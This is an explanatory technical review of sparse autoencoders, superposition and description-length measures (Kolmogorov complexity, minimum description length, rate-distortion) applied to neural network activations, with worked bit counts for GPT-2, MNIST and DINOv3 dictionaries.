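# Short descriptions of learned representations: sparse autoencoders, extracted programs and the cost of residual error

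## What a short description of a network would be

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically, through many small corrections that reduce the error on examples. The people who build a network therefore choose how it is trained but not the weights it ends up with. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of weights, and people can't tell what the model has learned just by reading them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out.

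Much of this research rests on the claim that, in the right vocabulary, what a network has learned fits into far less space than the raw numbers do. Some researchers offer a dictionary of features, only a few of which are present at any moment, and others a computer program that does what the network does. We can measure the length of both kinds of description in bits, and both usually leave something out. Judging them requires some vocabulary from interpretability and information theory, the mathematical study of codes and messages.

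### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token's position. Activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. If a layer has d numbers per position, its activations are points in a d-dimensional space, and in many layers each coordinate corresponds to one neuron.

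A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as the text being in Arabic. Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings. It lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

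Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so features often do not correspond to single neurons. The leading explanation is superposition. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A layer can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present together. Projecting the activation onto one feature's direction to measure its strength then also picks up a little of every other feature present, which is called interference.

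Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect by training a small network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. The network stored more features when they were rarer. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and the methods that search for superposed features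 can return interpretable ones where no superposition exists.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output through an intermediate code. The classic kind has a narrow code, with fewer numbers than the input, so it has to compress. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a wide code, usually several times wider than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero for any one input. The reasoning, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that a body of text spans very many concepts while a single sentence contains few.

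For an activation x, an SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

The first line is the encoder. W is a matrix with one row for each latent (each unit of the SAE), b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second line is the decoder. The columns of V are the dictionary vectors, one per latent, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the dictionary vectors whose latents are active. Researchers collect a large number of activations from one place in a trained network and adjust W, V, b and c to make the following loss small:

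loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but that number has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, the usual training method, could not use it. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its latents and lengthening its dictionary vectors to compensate, so researchers typically hold the dictionary vectors at length one. A popular alternative, the TopK rule, replaces the penalty with an encoder that keeps the K largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero.

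Two numbers summarize the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input position. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the residual with the spread of the data around the mean activation x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1.

A two-dimensional example shows how FVU and L0 are calculated. Suppose the dictionary holds three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder projects onto those same vectors with no offsets. The dataset consists of the activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2), whose mean is zero. For (2, 0), the projections are 2, 0 and −1.2. ReLU removes the negative one, leaving one active latent with value 2, and the reconstruction is exact. The same happens for (0, 2). For (−2, −2), the projections are −2, −2 and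 2.8, so only the last latent is active and the reconstruction is 2.8 times (−0.6, −0.8), or (−1.68, −2.24). The residual is (−0.32, 0.24), with squared length 0.16. The squared lengths of the three activations add up to 16, so the FVU is 0.16 ÷ 16, or 1%, at an L0 of 1.

Small changes to this example show a weakness in each sparsity rule. An activation of (2, 2) needs two latents, so TopK with K = 1 loses half of the activation's squared length. Under the penalty with λ = 0.4, the best value for the latent that represents (−2, −2) falls from 2.8 to 2.6, even though the activation has not changed. Researchers call this bias shrinkage.

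Neither L0 nor FVU shows whether the latents match the features the network uses. Another check, which Barez and colleagues list among the standard ones, is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the network's predictions become.

### The length of the shortest program

A code with few active latents is sparse, but sparsity is not yet a length in bits. The most general definition of such a length is Kolmogorov complexity, which three researchers (Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin) introduced independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts:

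K(x) = the smallest length of p such that U(p) = x

Here p is a program, written as a string of bits, and U is a fixed general-purpose computer or programming language.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly contains the entire sequence. A third has about four 0s for every 1 but no other pattern, so it can be compressed, but only to a fixed fraction of its length. The digits of π look patternless, yet a program of constant size can generate any number of them, given that number as input.

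Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, and each program prints at most one string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give 2^(m−n) as an upper bound on the fraction of n-bit strings with a complexity of m bits or less. Fewer than one string in a million therefore has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. An arbitrary table of numbers the size of a language model would almost certainly have no short description, so a short description of a trained network would be a real finding about that network.

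Changing the language changes the measure by at most a constant. Adding a Java-to-LISP translator, whose length does not depend on the object, turns a short Java program for the object into a LISP program. The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but Grünwald warns that for small ones the result may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. The same warning applies to networks, so a description's length means little unless the language is also stated. A network that parses dates has a very short description in a language with a built-in command for parsing dates, and its description would be a single name in a language whose library contained the network itself.

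No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a program C could. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, use C to find the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity is at least N. This second program contains C, a short loop and the number N. Writing down N takes only about log₂ N bits, so for a large enough N the whole program is shorter than N bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than N bits can print, which is a contradiction. Brute-force search fails for a related reason. Some candidate programs run forever, and no general test can identify them in advance.

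Exhibiting a program proves that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. The description lengths that researchers report for networks are therefore upper bounds.

### Codes, models and permitted error

Working codes rely on probabilities. If sender and receiver agree that an event has probability p, the best code spends about log₂(1/p) bits on it, so common events get short codewords and rare events long ones. The average over all events is the entropy of the source:

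H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Shannon proved that the best achievable average code length lies between H and H + 1 bits per message. Coding long sequences as a whole spreads that extra bit over many symbols. For the lopsided sequence, the entropy is about 0.72 bits per symbol, so 10,000 symbols take about 7,220 bits.

The receiver, however, has to know the probabilities, and sending them costs bits too. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both. Among the candidate models M, it selects the one that minimizes

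L(M) + L(data given M)

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(data given M) is the number that describe the data once the receiver has the model. A message of this form is a two-part code. For the lopsided sequence, the model can be the number of 1s. There are 10,001 possibilities, which takes 14 bits, and the total comes to roughly 7,230 bits instead of 10,000. For the fair coin the same 14 bits buy nothing.

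Grünwald illustrates the balance with curves through data points. A straight line has a short description but leaves large errors, which the second part of the message must encode. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its many coefficients make the first part long. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total. The first part is awkward to define for neural networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a two-part code must round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision alters the trade-off.

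A two-part code reproduces the data exactly. Descriptions of activations rarely do, and strictly speaking they cannot, since an arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits. Rate-distortion theory deals with codes that permit a stated amount of error. Let d(X, Y) be the distortion, a measure of how badly the description Y reproduces the original X. The fewest bits per item that keep the average distortion at or below a level Δ are

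R(Δ) = min I(X; Y), over all encodings Y with average d(X, Y) ≤ Δ

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that Y conveys about X. Take a number drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², with squared error as the distortion. With no bits at all, the receiver's best guess is the mean and the error is σ². With one bit, the best code reports only whether the number lies above or below the mean, and about 36% of the variance remains. Coding many such numbers jointly can bring this down to 25%, and every further bit per number divides the remaining error by four.

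FVU is a distortion in this sense, based on squared error. Squared error weights all directions in activation space equally, but the network's later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Distortion can also be measured by the increase in the network's own loss, and a description that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

### Activations, weights and input-output behavior

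A claim that a network has a short description may be about its activations on some dataset, its weights, or the function it computes from inputs to outputs. Information theory treats functions much as it treats strings. Grünwald and Vitányi define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to learned models. Many settings of the weights may produce the same function, and the function's description length is that of the shortest hypothesis that produces it.

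A network's function can have a much shorter description than its weights. For example, one line of code describes the function of a network that reports whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of 1s, but the network's weights can be almost arbitrarily hard to describe. Elhage and colleagues note why this is possible for word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at a model's input): one can multiply the embedding by a random invertible matrix, multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, and get an identical model. In any network that has such a layer, a random matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, at 16 bits per entry, adds up to 16 million bits of noise to the weights without changing the function.

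Activations can also take longer to describe than the weights or the function. A network that copies its input has weights and a function that take a few words to describe, but if its inputs are coin tosses, its activations are incompressible. The reverse happens when the dataset is small. A large language model processing a single sentence produces perhaps a few dozen vectors at a given layer, far less data than its billions of weights. The description length of activations therefore depends on the dataset, and an SAE that reconstructs activations well on English prose may do poorly on computer code.

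A receiver who already has the weights and the inputs can recompute every activation exactly, so an SAE saves them no storage. Its value, if any, is a vocabulary that makes the activations understandable, and counting bits is a way to test whether that vocabulary fits them.

Programs mostly describe the function a network computes. Program synthesis is the automatic search for code that meets a specification, which may be a logical formula, a set of worked examples or, as here, the behavior of a trained network. Researchers did similar work in the 1990s, extracting finite state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed number of states, from recurrent neural networks. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between that work and recent efforts to find the mechanisms inside language models. Even when a search succeeds, matching the network on a finite set of test inputs does not show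 that the program matches it on every possible input, unless there are few enough to check them all. The program may also produce the same outputs in a different way. For example, a loop that counts 1s and a table with 2²⁰ stored answers can compute the same function of 20 bits, and neither need resemble what happens inside the network. A description's length therefore does not determine its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes inside as well as at the output.

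### Precursors from the 1990s

The idea behind SAEs comes from neuroscience and signal processing. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sums of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues recount that these patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. This method, called sparse coding, usually finds the best coefficients for the patterns by running a new optimization for every input. That is too slow for the amount of data a language model produces, so an SAE uses an encoder to predict the coefficients in one step.

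Hinton and Zemel made the link to description length in 1993, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*. They imagined a sender who uses an autoencoder to transmit a set of vectors to a receiver. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the values of the hidden units (the codes), the residuals, and, once, the weights that turn codes into reconstructions. If both sides assume that the residuals follow a bell curve of fixed width, the number of bits for the residuals is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, so the familiar training loss is already a count of bits. Hinton and Zemel left out the bits for the weights because they assumed enough data to make that fixed number negligible. That assumption less obviously holds for a dictionary with millions of entries.

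They tested the scheme on 200 small images of curves, each 8 by 12 pixels and determined by five underlying numbers. A network with four groups of six hidden units, which picked one unit from each group, described a new image in about 25 bits, 7 for the code and 18 for the residual. A network that picked a single unit out of 24 used 4 bits for the code and 36 for the residual. A linear network related to principal components analysis, a standard method for summarizing data with a few directions, left a slightly smaller residual but needed many more bits for its code.

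In a companion paper, *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton (1993) trained hidden units whose joint activity formed a bump of standard shape in a low-dimensional space. Many units were active at once, so the code was not sparse, but it took few bits to send because the position of the bump's center was enough to reconstruct the rest of the bump.

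## Counting the bits in a sparse code

Hinton and Zemel imagined a sender who transmits vectors using an autoencoder. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) gave SAEs the same role in *Interpretability as Compression*. The vectors in their version are a language model's activations on some dataset. Their description lengths are therefore for the activations, not for the model's weights or input-output behavior.

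Researchers use L0 as a stand-in for interpretability because human ratings are slow and expensive, and training cannot optimize them directly. But if a low L0 is all that counts, the best SAE has an enormous dictionary with one entry for every activation in the dataset, which gives an L0 of 1 and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues wanted a better target than sparsity, and they argue that description length is usually lowest at a more moderate width and sparsity.

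### The SAE as a message

The receiver has to be able to rebuild every activation to within a tolerance ε. The tolerance can apply to the squared error or to the increase in the network's loss. The sender transmits a code z for each activation and, once, the decoder that turns codes into reconstructions:

description length = bits for the codes + bits for the decoder

The receiver never needs the encoder. Like Hinton and Zemel, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume there is enough data to ignore the bits needed to send the decoder. They also leave out the residual, which Hinton and Zemel count, because it falls within the allowed tolerance. They don't count the English labels that people attach to latents either.

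The simplest code lists the active latents. For each one, the sender gives its index in the dictionary and its value. With D latents in the dictionary, an index takes log₂ D bits, and if the sender rounds values to B bits, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary usually permits a lower L0 at the same error, but each active latent takes more bits to encode. Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent, so a small drop in L0 can offset this. With B = 7, D = 25,000 and an L0 of 65, doubling D shortens the code if L0 falls to 62 or lower.

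A sender and receiver who know how often each latent takes each value can use fewer bits. The average number of bits per token for each latent is then the entropy of its rounded values, including zero, and the total per token is the sum of these entropies over the dictionary. For example, if a latent is active on 1% of tokens and then has one of 128 equally likely values, telling the receiver whether it is active takes an average of 0.081 bits per token, and sending its value takes another 0.07, for a total of 0.151. Sending its value with its index in a dictionary of 25,000 latents would take 0.216.

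### Independent additivity

Summing the entropies means coding each latent as if the others carried no information about it. If some latents tend to occur together, a joint code would be shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues give up that saving on purpose, because they want people to be able to understand each latent without checking the rest. They call this property independent additivity. An explanation e has it if

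e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

so that explaining several active latents together amounts to explaining each one separately. A dictionary of 25,000 latents contains about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn what every pair means.

An SAE's linear decoder has the property as far as reconstruction goes, since each active latent adds its own vector regardless of which other latents are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow trees, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is, because a person can read each tree as one unit. They exclude general nonlinear decoders, where the effect of one entry may depend on all the others.

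Codes can be much shorter when nobody needs to read their individual entries. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) describes learned compressors for the activations that pass from one part of a transformer to the next. At one layer, 150 bits per token were enough to match the original model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. The uncompressed activations took 12,288 bits, at 16 bits per number. This result is not directly comparable with an SAE's code length, because matching a model's predictions is a different requirement from matching its activations.

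### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their bound to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 768 numbers per position. Joseph Bloom's open-source SAE for layer 8 has an L0 of 65 and a dictionary of about 25,000 latents. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 7 bits per value, because latents are never negative and need no sign. The cost is

65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

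Sending the 768 numbers themselves at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

The third case is the extreme of sparsity, a dictionary with one entry for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ entries and an index takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999. Their own formula adds the 7 bits for the value instead of multiplying by them, which gives 2,006. With that total, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the extreme dictionary's code is 1.4 times as long instead of ten times. The extreme dictionary's code also becomes shorter than the raw activation's.

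Even 2,006 bits is too high for a real dataset. A dictionary with one entry for each activation in a dataset of a billion tokens needs an index of only 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. This dictionary is ruled out by the number of bits needed to send its billion vectors, which the calculation omits.

The comparison with the raw activation is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the raw numbers are almost exact. Rate-distortion theory allows a fairer comparison, with an ideal code that has the same error but no features. In the worst case, where the activations follow a bell curve and vary equally in all directions, each bit per number divides the error by four. Reaching an error of 7% then takes about 1.9 bits per number, or 1,473 bits for all 768. The ideal code would therefore be at most 5% longer than the SAE's,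 and it could well be shorter for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. So the example shows that a readable code can be fairly short, but not that features save bits compared with every other lossy code.

### Precision, index codes and priors

One of three conventions that affect these totals is the precision B. Each extra bit per value adds 65 bits to the SAE's code and 768 to the raw activation's, so finer rounding favors the SAE. The raw code is 2.5 times as long as the SAE's at 4 bits per value, 3.8 times at 7 bits, and 6.2 times at 16 bits.

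The index code matters more, because indices account for 950 of the 1,405 bits in the GPT-2 example. A list of active latents also conveys their order, which the receiver doesn't need. Naming one set of 65 latents out of all sets of that size takes 648 bits, which lowers the total to about 1,100. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which uses a later version of the accounting with terms for the residual and the dictionary, likewise finds that naming the active units takes the most bits.

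The third convention is the prior, the probability that sender and receiver assign to each possible code before seeing it. Code lengths follow from probabilities, so choosing a code means choosing a probability model. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) did this for images in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*. They fitted separate models to the coefficients, the dictionary and the errors, accounted for rounding, and checked that the result was shorter than the raw data. They could then use the code length to choose the size of the dictionary.

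Stating which latents of the GPT-2 SAE are active takes 652 bits under a prior in which all latents are equally common. If some latents are much more common than others, a prior that reflects this takes fewer bits, but the receiver then needs 25,000 frequencies, which count as part of the decoder's description length.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

To choose among SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose five steps:

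1. Set the tolerance ε.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Estimate the entropy of each rounded latent and add the entropies up.
5. Pick the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs reconstructed the images themselves rather than another network's activations. All of them used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, whereas TopK fixes the number for each input. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each nonzero value to about 5 bits changed the error by roughly 0.0001, about as much as the error varied between the SAEs.

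Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long codes because each input took many values to describe. Their latents looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit or, in the most extreme case, like the dense patterns of principal components analysis. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long codes, because each index took many bits, and their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

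This is the result one would hope for, and minimizing L0 would not have found it. But it comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by eye. The procedure also requires training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss instead.

The idea that such a minimum might reveal the true number of features appeared earlier in "Features as The Simplest Factorization", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), which proposes it as a definition of features. The note was meant to provide a criterion for choosing the size of the dictionary when activations are decomposed into a sparse code and a dictionary. It sorts the entries of both into 100-bin histograms, calculates how many bits each entry would take given its bin's frequency, and adds up the bits. Unlike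 the GPT-2 calculation, this total includes the dictionary.

They made synthetic data by projecting sparse vectors at random into 32 dimensions, then tried to recover the vectors with dictionaries of different sizes. When they plotted error against total information, the curve turned back, or "bounced", at the true number of features. They wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist, and asked readers to treat the work like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and colleagues count their MNIST minimum as a similar bounce in real data. But nobody knows the true number of features in MNIST, so that minimum cannot confirm that the method finds it.

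### Feature splitting

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Only some of these splits draw a useful distinction. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an SAE with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

They model a useless split with two yes-or-no features, A and B. One SAE has a latent for each feature and reconstructs the combination by adding their vectors. Another has three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. Writing p_AB for the probability that both features are present, and H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, the costs are

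two latents: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

three latents: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

L0 is always lower with three latents, by exactly p_AB. The number of bits may go either way. If each feature is present on 10% of tokens, the results are:

| Probability of both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
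| 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the code if the features are independent. When they usually occur together, it saves more than a quarter of the bits. Splitting begins to shorten the code at a joint probability of about 0.025, which is a correlation of only about 0.16.

These differences come from assuming independent additivity and so coding each latent separately. The two SAEs distinguish the same four cases, so a joint code would use the same number of bits for both, 0.938 if the features are independent and 0.680 if their joint probability is 0.08.

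The preference also depends on the conventions. Under the simpler bound, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, adding one latent lengthens the indices by 0.004 bits per token, while lowering L0 by 0.01 saves 0.15 bits. Splitting then shortens the description even for independent features. It also does so if A and B have a strength as well as a presence, the strengths always agree, and the sender uses 7 bits for each strength. The description then takes 2.34 bits with two latents and 2.28 with three. If the strengths vary separately, one combined latent can't reproduce them, so the two codes can't be compared at equal error.

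Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, start from the same sender and receiver but measure length by L0 itself. They ask when an SAE that is too narrow for all the concepts in the data should merge some of them. Suppose there are three concepts with perpendicular directions, each either absent or present at full strength, and only two latents. If the concepts are independent and each is present 60% of the time, leaving one out gives an average squared error of 0.6, while merging two gives 0.48, since the merged latent is wrong only when exactly one of the two is present. Merging is better here even though the concepts are uncorrelated, because the choice depends on how often concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues show that even strongly correlated concepts may not be worth merging. For independent concepts that are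 present less than half the time, which is the usual assumption about features, leaving one out is better in this example.

Standard SAE training penalizes the sum of the latents' values rather than bits or L0, and this penalty favors splitting more consistently than either. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty proportional to 2, while a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty proportional to √2, about 1.41. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, with enough width, the loss has an optimal solution in which every data point activates just one latent. The fine splits in a wide SAE may therefore reflect its training loss and be weak evidence about the network.

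### Animals and birds

Many features are related as general and specific. Every bird is an animal, so a feature for animals is present whenever a feature for birds is. A conventional SAE tends to represent the two with one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with a tree code, in which the sender first states whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. The costs are

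separate latents: H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B)

tree: H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A)

where A now stands for animals and B for birds. The tree is always shorter. L0 is higher, however, because a bird activates two latents, so an SAE that minimizes L0 would never choose it. (The paper's formula for the tree's L0 adds the proportion of animals that are birds where it should add the probability of a bird, which looks like a slip.)

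The saving is tiny for rare features. If 10% of tokens concern animals and 4% concern birds, separate latents need 0.570 bits and the tree needs 0.566, but the tree raises L0 from 0.10 to 0.14. A better argument for the tree is that it has a latent that is active on every animal, and this latent adds no bits to the description.

Conventional SAEs often lack latents that can be interpreted independently. A latent for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a latent for "short" covers that case instead, which researchers call absorption. The decoder is still additive, but nobody can tell from the S latent alone whether a word starts with S, so the SAE only partly satisfies independent additivity.

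Dorrell shows that the standard loss leads to this outcome. If one latent is active only when another is, the pair cannot be part of an optimal solution unless both point in the same direction. Splitting and absorption both remove the overlap. Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. On the kind of text used in training, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents violated it. Some pairs violated it on French and German text and on code.

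Other training objectives may keep the general latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict that general features that disappear as an SAE grows should return once it is large enough, if its sparsity limit is not too tight. Their theory allows up to K active latents per input and does not reward using fewer, whereas the penalty in Dorrell's analysis always does. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. At every level of the hierarchies they tested (word prefixes, places and species), recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features vanished at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones.

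Researchers can also build the hierarchy into the SAE, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does with explicit parent and child latents. In its tests, this design and the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, both showed less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE. The tests scored splitting and absorption directly, so they don't show whether the codes are shorter.

### Counting effective features

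Entropy can also serve to count features instead of bits. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use it to measure how many features a layer holds in superposition. They train an SAE on the layer and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity, which is the sum of its values over a dataset divided by the sum for all latents. The number of effective features is

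F = e^H(p), with H(p) = Σ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ)

and the degree of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Ten latents with equal shares give F = 10. If one latent has half of the activity and five others have a tenth each, F is about 4.5. A ψ above 1 means, on this definition, that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons and that they must interfere.

The logarithm of F is the code length needed to name the latent responsible for one unit of activity. F is not a description length, because a code for an activation has to name every active latent and send its value. Equating F with a number of neurons is a further interpretation, which Bereska and colleagues checked on toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. In 100 networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, the estimate from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from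 the weights.

The measure gave plausible results in several other settings. Small networks that reverse or sort sequences had a ψ of at most 1, and compressing them further destroyed their performance instead of producing superposition. In a network learning modular addition, F dropped sharply when the network began to generalize beyond its training examples. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, raised F to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. The increase conflicts with the suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition.

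The absolute counts are less trustworthy. If every latent splits into two equally active ones, F doubles even though the network has not changed. On a task with a known, limited number of features, F leveled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when the penalty was weak. In an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active at least once. Bereska and colleagues give the effective number as 5,600 in one part of their paper and as about 10,000, or twenty per neuron, in another. They recommend using F only to compare networks under identical SAE settings.

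## Adding the residual to the bill

The 1,405-bit code that Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated for GPT-2 loses 7% of the variance, so comparing its length with the 5,376 bits of the almost exact raw numbers is not very informative. A sender can shorten any lossy message by accepting more error, down to sending nothing, which takes no bits and leaves an FVU of 1.

Two description lengths are therefore comparable only at the same distortion. One way to match the distortion is to allow the rival code the same error, as in the earlier comparison with an ideal code. The other, which Hinton and Zemel used, is to send the residual too, precisely enough that the SAE's message is as accurate as the raw numbers.

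### A four-part code

*Structuring Sparsity* sends the residual. It studies DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that represents each patch of an image as a vector of 768 numbers. The description length of one activation has four parts:

description length = support + coefficients + residual + dictionary ÷ N

The support says which latents are active, the coefficients are their values, and N is the number of tokens (image patches, in this case) that share the dictionary. For an SAE with G latents, of which k are active, the estimates are

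support = log₂(number of ways to choose k latents from G)

coefficients = Σ pᵢ × ½ log₂(sᵢ²/δ), over all latents

residual = Σ ½ log₂(rⱼ²/δ), over all directions

dictionary = G(d − 1) × ½ log₂ N

The number of bits for the support, the set of active latents, is exact. For example, choosing 32 latents from 32,768 takes 362 bits. The bits for the coefficients and the residual come from the rate-distortion formula for normal distributions, with δ as the permitted error. Latent i is active on a share pᵢ of tokens, and sᵢ² is the variance of its value when it is active. The residual varies more in some directions than in others, so rⱼ² is its variance along its j-th principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions in which the residual's variation is uncorrelated. A direction with less variance than δ takes no bits, since omitting it keeps the error within δ.

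Each dictionary vector has length one, so it has d − 1 free numbers. Each number takes ½ log₂ N bits because N tokens can determine it only to within about 1/√N. With 32,768 latents, the dictionary adds 250 bits per token when spread over one million tokens, and about 3 bits when spread over 100 million.

The researchers calculated the total for 288 trained dictionaries at permitted errors of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the variance. The permitted error determines how many bits the residual adds. For example, if an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, spread evenly over 768 directions, the residual takes no bits at a permitted error of 20% but 1,276 bits at 1%, which is probably more than the rest of the message.

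In practice, log₂(1 + r²/δ) replaces log₂(r²/δ), so the total changes smoothly when a direction crosses the threshold. The smooth version still adds bits for directions below the threshold. If every direction of the residual has half the permitted variance, the original formula gives 0 bits and the smooth one gives about 225. The totals are therefore better for comparing dictionaries than for estimating how many bits a real sender would need.

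### The break-even rule

How accurate an SAE has to be before its code pays for itself follows from a short derivation. It is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose the activations follow a bell curve with the same variance σ² in each of d directions, and the residual does too, with variance FVU × σ². Both senders must reach the same final error δ per direction, which is no larger than the residual's variance. Their messages then take

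without the SAE: (d/2) log₂(σ²/δ)

with the SAE: C + (d/2) log₂(FVU × σ²/δ)

where C is the length of the SAE's code. Subtracting the second from the first gives the number of bits saved:

(d/2) log₂(1/FVU) − C

The final error δ cancels out, so the SAE saves the same number of bits however precise the final reconstruction is. Higher precision requires a larger total number of bits, so the saving is a smaller percentage of that total.

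For GPT-2, d is 768 and the FVU is 0.07, so the first term is 1,473 bits. The SAE's code takes 1,405 bits, which leaves a saving of 68 bits, or about 1% of the 5,376. With the residual ignored, the saving looked like 74%. Even the 1% is fragile, since an SAE with an FVU of 0.08 would lengthen the message by 6 bits.

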